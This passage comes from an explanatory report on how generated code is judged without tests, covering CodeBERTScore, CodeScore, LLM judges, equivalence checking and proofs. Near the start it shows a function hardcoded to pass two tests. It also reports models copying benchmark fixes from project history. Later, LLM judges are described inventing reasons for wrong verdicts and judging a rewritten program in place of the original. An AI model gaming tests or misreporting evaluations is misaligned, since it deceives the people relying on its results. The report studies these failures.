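The largest expense is usually people's time. FrontierCode's developers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in the first version. Automation can be far cheaper when a reference already exists. Yu and colleagues spent $4.98 for each task whose tests they strengthened.

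Some programs give different outputs each time they run. If a program uses random numbers or the current time, the tester can often set these values in advance. Concurrent programs are harder to control, and a single test run will usually miss an error that appears in one run out of a hundred, even with an input that can trigger it.

Programs can also fit the tests without solving the task. The two tests of `count_below` have the answers 2 and 1, and this function passes both:

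```
def count_below ( xs , limit ) :
    return 2 if 2 in xs else 1
```

Keeping the tests hidden makes this less likely, but models may have seen the solutions during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a specific parameter name, which GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's later release notes. Models can also look solutions up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded history. Epoch AI deletes the later history before each run and blocks internet access.

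Finally, a lot of code can't run by itself. A Java method, for example, usually needs the rest of its class and the libraries the class uses. CONCODE, a collection of 2,000 Java methods from GitHub, has no tests, so researchers have graded generated methods by comparing them with the originals.

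## Judging programs without tests

When a program has no tests, researchers can still try to assess what it does instead of how closely it resembles a reference. They can use a metric based on a trained language model, ask a general-purpose model to judge the program, or try to prove mathematically that the program is correct.

### CodeBERTScore

BLEU counts a token as either matched or unmatched, while CodeBERTScore, which Zhou and colleagues designed, allows partial matches. The language model CodeBERT converts each token of the candidate and the reference into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that depends on the token and the text around it. The metric then compares every candidate token with every reference token by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

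```
precision = average over candidate tokens of the best similarity to any reference token
recall    = average over reference tokens of the best similarity to any candidate token
F1        = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

To predict test results, Zhou and colleagues used a variant called F3, which gives recall more weight. CodeBERT reads the task description along with each program. The description's tokens aren't compared, but they influence the code's vectors. Including the description raised the Kendall correlation from 0.50 to 0.52.

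Partial matching helps with correct programs that are written differently from the reference. For example, `math.sqrt(x)` and `x ** 0.5` share only the token `x`, but CodeBERTScore matches parts of `sqrt` with parts of `0.5`. CodeBERTScore can also rank a program with a logic error below a correct one. One Java task is to count how often a string occurs in another, including overlaps. A faulty candidate misses the overlaps because it skips the full length of the string after each match. METEOR scores this candidate above a correct one, while CodeBERTScore scores the correct one higher. Zhou and colleagues chose the example to show their metric's advantage, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

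Functions with similar purposes can still behave differently. Another example from the paper matches `shutil.rmtree(folder)` with `os.rmdir(folder)` because both delete a folder. But `os.rmdir` works only if the folder is empty, so using it in place of `shutil.rmtree` could break a program.

### Why a wrong operator barely moves the vectors

CodeBERT learned its vectors largely by predicting hidden tokens from the surrounding text. The operators `<` and `<=` appear in almost the same surroundings, so they get similar vectors. Maveli and colleagues likewise say that the altered programs that were hardest for the models they tested are close to the originals in the vector space but behave in opposite ways.

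CodeBERTScore may not compare these two operators. According to Zhou and colleagues, it compares only arithmetic operators and tokens that contain letters or digits. That leaves 19 of the 28 tokens in `count_below`, which are the same whether the program uses `<` or `<=`. The error can affect the score only through small changes in the vectors of those tokens.

CodeBERTScore counts an arithmetic operator as one token in an average. If the candidate had `n - 1` in place of `n + 1`, and the minus sign had a similarity of 0 to everything in the reference, precision would drop by 1/19, to about 0.95. The actual drop would be smaller because the minus sign would partly match the plus sign. CodeBERTScore can also weight tokens by rarity, which would further reduce the effect of a common operator.

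Scores for unrelated programs are high too. Random pairs of Java programs score 0.78 on average, so Zhou and colleagues suggest rescaling the scores to make that value 0. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but leaves the ranking unchanged.

*CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which CodeBERTScore ranks a program that crashes above a correct one. The task is to sort the letters within each word of a sentence. One candidate is nearly identical to the reference but crashes because it omits a step that joins the sorted letters. It scores 0.990. A correct candidate that goes through the sentence letter by letter scores 0.800, barely more than the 0.796 for a function that does nothing.

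### What CodeBERTScore does measure

Atharva Naik's *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* found a correlation of only 0.16 between CodeBERTScore, which uses a language model to compare programs, and passing the tests. CodeBERTScore correlated much more strongly with edit similarity, which is based on a count of changed characters and which Dibia and colleagues used to measure the effort of correcting a program. The Kendall coefficient was 0.72, which means that, ignoring ties, the two measures put 86% of pairs in the same order. They therefore gave largely the same information about these programs.

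Naik also found that CodeBERTScore handles variable renaming fairly well. Replacing the variable names in the candidates with generic ones lowered the average score only from 0.88 to 0.85 and changed the ranking of the programs little.

### Learning to predict test results

CodeBERT was trained without information about whether programs worked. In *CodeScore*, Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023) addressed this by training UniXcoder, a small language model for code, to predict from a program's text the share of tests it would pass. For training data, they collected programs that several language models had written for APPS problems, ran each on an average of 181 tests per problem, and recorded the share it passed.

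The CodeScore model takes the candidate program along with the reference solution, the task description, or both. It predicts the share of tests the program would pass, which is the CodeScore, and the probability that the program runs without an error. Training reduces the squared error of the first prediction and penalizes wrong predictions of the second.

The second prediction was over 90% accurate on HumanEval programs, which the model had not trained on. It is useful for detecting crashes, but a program with a logic error runs without crashing, so only the first prediction can reveal the error.

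On held-out APPS programs, CodeScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the share of tests passed, compared with 0.15 for CodeBLEU and 0.18 for CodeBERTScore. CodeScore took about 19 minutes to score 33,395 programs, while running all the tests took about six days.

However, only 0.11% of those programs, about 37, passed every test. The 0.70 correlation therefore mainly shows that CodeScore can rank incorrect programs by how badly they fail. The HumanEval results are more relevant to correctness because 16% of those programs passed every test. CodeScore's correlation there was 0.66, twice CodeBLEU's 0.33.

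These results are hard to reconcile with Dristi and Dwyer's finding that CodeScore gave an average of 0.98 to mutants that fail on every input. The training data probably explains the discrepancy. CodeScore predicts a test result without calculating any of the program's outputs, so it has to rely on patterns in the text. If programs that closely resemble the reference usually pass in its training data, CodeScore has reason to give a mutant a high score even though the mutant fails.

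### Early LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. In *ICE-Score*, Zhuo (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a task description and a program, and told it to identify what the task required, check whether the program did all of it, and score the program's functional correctness from 0 to 4. The prompt could also include a reference solution.

Without a reference solution, ICE-Score had an average Kendall correlation of 0.336 with test results on HumanEval, compared with 0.253 for CodeBLEU. Its advantage varied by language, and in Python its correlation was 0.279, compared with 0.276 for METEOR, a metric that only matches words. Adding the reference solution made no difference to the average when Zhuo compared programs for the same problem, but it raised the correlation from 0.313 to 0.409 when he pooled the programs for all problems.

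One way to use an LLM judge is to ask it directly for a score. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) calls this "Direct Assess" and presents SWE-Judge, which combines several strategies and gave more accurate scores than ICE-Score.

Tong and Zhang's CodeJudge separates the analysis from the verdict. The judge first lists the task's requirements, goes through the program's logic and reports any requirement the program doesn't meet. It then uses that report to decide whether the program is correct. The table shows how often GPT-3.5's verdicts matched the test results under three prompts. "Direct question" means asking only whether the program is correct, and an ICE-Score of 4 counts as "correct".

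| Prompt | HumanEval-X | APPS, competition level | BigCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question, with reference | 76.0% | 52.7% | 65.8% |
| Direct question, no reference | 65.2% | 40.3% | 41.7% |
| ICE-Score, with reference | 70.9% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| ICE-Score, no reference | 62.5% | 52.0% | 46.5% |
| CodeJudge, with reference | 80.6% | 68.3% | 74.6% |
| CodeJudge, no reference | 73.1% | 57.0% | 54.6% |

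CodeJudge was the most accurate in every column, but without a reference it was only slightly better than random guessing on the two harder collections. Giving it a reference raised its accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points.

Supplying a reference can also make the judge less accurate. Tong and Zhang had it rate the usefulness of short Python answers from the CoNaLa dataset, and its ratings agreed less with programmers' ratings with the reference than without it. They suspect that the judge gave too much weight to differences between the answer and the reference, as similarity metrics do.

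Of 600 CodeJudge errors examined, 53% came from misreading the program's logic, 26% from misunderstanding the task, and 21% from treating error handling as required when it wasn't. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step within CodeJudge's procedure made it slightly less accurate. Sometimes the model began with a wrong verdict and then invented reasons for it. In other cases it found the error, wrote a corrected version of the program and judged that instead of the original.

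### How often judges accept wrong programs

An accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong code and rejecting correct code, which matter differently to someone looking for logic errors. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues report them separately in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. Eight models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, written either by the same models or by people. The judges saw the task description but no reference. Crupi and colleagues had already removed tasks whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass.

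The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, a model from late 2023.

| Language | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Java | 50% | 28% |
| Python | 35% | 54% |

If half of all programs were correct, about 59% of the Java programs this judge accepted would be correct, and about 57% of the Python programs. CodeJudge's prompt did no better overall than the one used to get these figures.

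GPT-4-turbo also rejected 47% of the human-written Java solutions, although all of them pass their tests. These solutions are the benchmark's references, so CodeBLEU would normally give them a perfect score. In contrast, GPT-4-turbo overrated programs written by language models, its own slightly more than the others.

Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of the eight judges' mistakes and attributed 37% of the wrong acceptances to a bug the judge had overlooked. Most of the others involved missing information about the surrounding code or an ambiguous description. Hallucination, such as criticism of statements that weren't in the program, caused 33% of the wrong rejections.

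GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 were also tested as judges on mutants, which are correct programs changed slightly to introduce a bug. The test started with 332 correct programs that both models had accepted. Each program was turned into a mutant and a harmless variant, which might rename a variable or replace a `for` loop with a `while` loop. Both models rejected at least 88% of the mutants in each language, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. This is a major advantage of LLM judges, because similarity metrics give mutants nearly perfect scores.

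Part of that success may come from a tendency to reject any altered program. Among harmless variants of programs it had accepted, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% in Java and 36% in Python. GPT-3.5 rejected about half. But GPT-4-turbo rejected far more mutants than harmless variants, which suggests that its judgments depended partly on what the programs do.

The same judge missed half of the wrong Java programs in the main experiment. Planted errors may be easier to detect because they conflict with the rest of an otherwise sensible program. If a model misinterprets the task, its whole program can be consistent with that misinterpretation, and a judge that interprets the description the same way will not detect the error.

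### Choosing the better of two programs

Judges have improved quickly since then. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models as judges on recent contest problems. Each model is given two programs for the same problem, one that passes all the tests and one that fails, and has to choose the correct one. It gets no reference, but the usual prompt has it write its own solution first and compare both programs with that solution. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

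| Judge | All pairs | Hard pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 53.2% | 43.4% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 66.3% | 43.2% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 79.2% | 56.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.0% | 62.2% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models can check and correct their own analysis, which GPT-3.5 evidently could not do well. The figures for hard pairs are low partly because a pair counted as hard if many of the strongest judges got it wrong.

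These results date from July 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so 82% is not the limit for a current judge. It also can't be compared directly with Crupi and colleagues' figures, because Jiang and colleagues' judges are given the information that exactly one of the two programs is correct, which isn't available when grading a single program.

When Jiang and colleagues had judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B, for instance, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7%, and gave both the same score in the other 47%. Its scores were therefore good evidence of which program was correct, but only when they differed.

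Swapping the order of the two programs also changed accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, although Gemini-2.5-Pro was affected least. In one comparison, Gemini-2.5-Pro was right on 90% of pairs written by Claude-3.7-Sonnet but only 73% of pairs it had written itself. A likely reason is that a stronger model makes mistakes mainly on harder problems, and those mistakes are harder to find. Judges therefore have to improve as code generators do to stay as reliable as they are now. Bias toward its own code can't be the main reason for Gemini's lower score, because that bias would apply equally to both programs in a pair, and the other judges also did worse on Gemini's programs.

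### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even the best judge can be wrong. A proof that the candidate is equivalent to the reference would settle the question, but no method can determine equivalence for every program. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property of what a program computes, unless every program has that property or none does. Some programs give the same results as `count_below` and others don't, so Rice's theorem applies to this property.

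A short argument shows why. Suppose a perfect equivalence checker existed, and take any program `p` and any input `data`. Now give the checker this candidate:

```
def candidate ( xs , limit ) :
    p ( data )
    return count_below ( xs , limit )
```

If `p` doesn't crash or change anything outside itself, the candidate returns the same results as `count_below` when `p` finishes and never returns when `p` runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether `p` finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

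The theorem still allows a checker that works for a limited class of programs or inputs, or one that sometimes returns "unknown". People and computers can also prove properties of particular programs, including most of those in this report.

### Finding the separating input

One practical method is bounded equivalence checking, which compares two programs only on inputs up to a chosen size. It translates both programs into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, such as the widely used Z3, which searches for values that make the formulas true.

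Suppose the bound is a list with one element, `x`. The loop in `count_below` then runs once, so the two versions reduce to this:

```
reference = 1 if x < limit,  otherwise 0
candidate = 1 if x <= limit, otherwise 0
find x and limit such that reference ≠ candidate
```

The results differ only if exactly one of the two comparisons, `x < limit` in the reference and `x <= limit` in the candidate, is true. Since `x < limit` implies `x <= limit`, this happens only when `x` equals `limit`. The solver can therefore return 0 for both `x` and `limit`. For the list [0] and a limit of 0, the reference returns 0 and the candidate returns 1.

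The solver finds the boundary from the formulas, without trying random lists until one contains the limit. It also avoids the main mistake of similarity metrics. If the candidate uses `limit > x` where the reference uses `x < limit`, the solver has to find values that make exactly one of these conditions true. No such values exist, so it reports that no one-element list separates the programs.

For longer lists, the checker writes out one copy of the loop body per element, up to a fixed bound. This still proves nothing about lists beyond the bound, so a program that fails only on lists of more than 1,000 elements would pass a check with a bound of ten.

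A proof by induction can cover lists of every length. For the `limit > x` version, both counts start at 0, and each pass through the loop keeps them equal because both programs make the same decision about the current element. The counts are therefore equal at the end. With `<=`, this argument fails at an element equal to the limit.

The version with `sum` is harder because it has no explicit counter to compare. The prover needs rules stating that `sum` adds up its inputs and that Python counts a true comparison as 1. For a program with a completely different algorithm, the proof may need several intermediate results that the solver can't find by itself, and the solver may then run out of time or return "unknown".

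The answer also depends on how the formulas represent the data. For whole numbers, `x < limit` and `not x >= limit` are equivalent. But floating-point numbers include NaN ("not a number"), for which `x < limit` and `x >= limit` are both false, so only `not x >= limit` would include a NaN in the count. A checker that assumed whole numbers would miss the difference.

### Can language models recognise equivalent programs?

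A language model could try to answer the same question without a solver. Maveli and colleagues (2024) asked eight open models whether pairs of Python functions were equivalent, using the dataset on which they had tested CodeBLEU. Random answers would give an average precision of about 42%. CodeLlama-13B scored 70.9%, but the larger CodeLlama-34B scored only 46.6%, and the other six models scored between 33.9% and 50.8%. ChrF, which only compares runs of characters, scored 55.3%, higher than seven of the eight models.

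Two of the models also received extra training on some kinds of change and were tested on a kind left out of the training. With one common training method, Llama2-7B scored between 62 and 96 out of 100 at recognising harmless changes, but below 4 for every kind of swapped operator or truth value. It seems to have learned to call two programs equivalent whenever they looked alike. The models tested are all much weaker than current ones, so the results are weak evidence of what a model could do now, but they do show that training on examples of equivalence doesn't necessarily teach a model to notice small harmful changes.

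### Machine-checked proofs

A language model can also write a proof for a separate program to check. The checker follows fixed logical rules and rejects any proof with an invalid step, so nobody has to trust the model's judgment. If the model is wrong about the code, its proof will normally fail.

Formal verification, which means proving that software has specified properties, has traditionally required years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

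A proof may cover only one property, for example that a program can't crash with a memory error. That is a much stronger guarantee than tests can give, but a program without memory errors can still calculate the wrong result. Both the `<` and the `<=` versions of `count_below` would pass such a check.

A proof is only as good as its specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. The table shows whether three versions of `count_below` meet four possible specifications, assuming whole-number inputs.

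| Specification | `x < limit` | `x <= limit` | Always returns 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It never crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The result is between 0 and the length of the list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The result is 0 if the list contains only the limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| The result is the number of elements less than the limit | Yes | No | No |

Only the last specification excludes both wrong programs, and it is almost as long as the program itself. Someone who confuses "below" with "at most" in the program could make the same mistake in the specification, and the checker would accept a proof of the faulty version. The risk is smaller when the specification is much simpler than the program. For example, a sorting program can be long and complicated, but its specification only requires the output to be in order and contain the same elements as the input.

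Equivalence checking uses the reference as the specification, so a checker that used HumanEval's faulty date function as the reference would accept an exact copy and reject a corrected version.

### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | What it needs | Logic errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBERTScore | A reference | Almost any error that changes only a few tokens |
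| CodeScore | A reference, a description or both, and training programs with test results | Errors in programs that look like ones that usually pass |
| LLM judge | A description, and preferably a reference | Errors in plausible code, especially if the judge misreads the task in the same way |
| Bounded equivalence check | A reference, and a tool that can translate both programs into formulas | Errors that appear only beyond the bound, and errors also present in the reference |
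| Machine-checked proof | A formal specification and a proof | Errors in behavior that the specification omits or describes wrongly |
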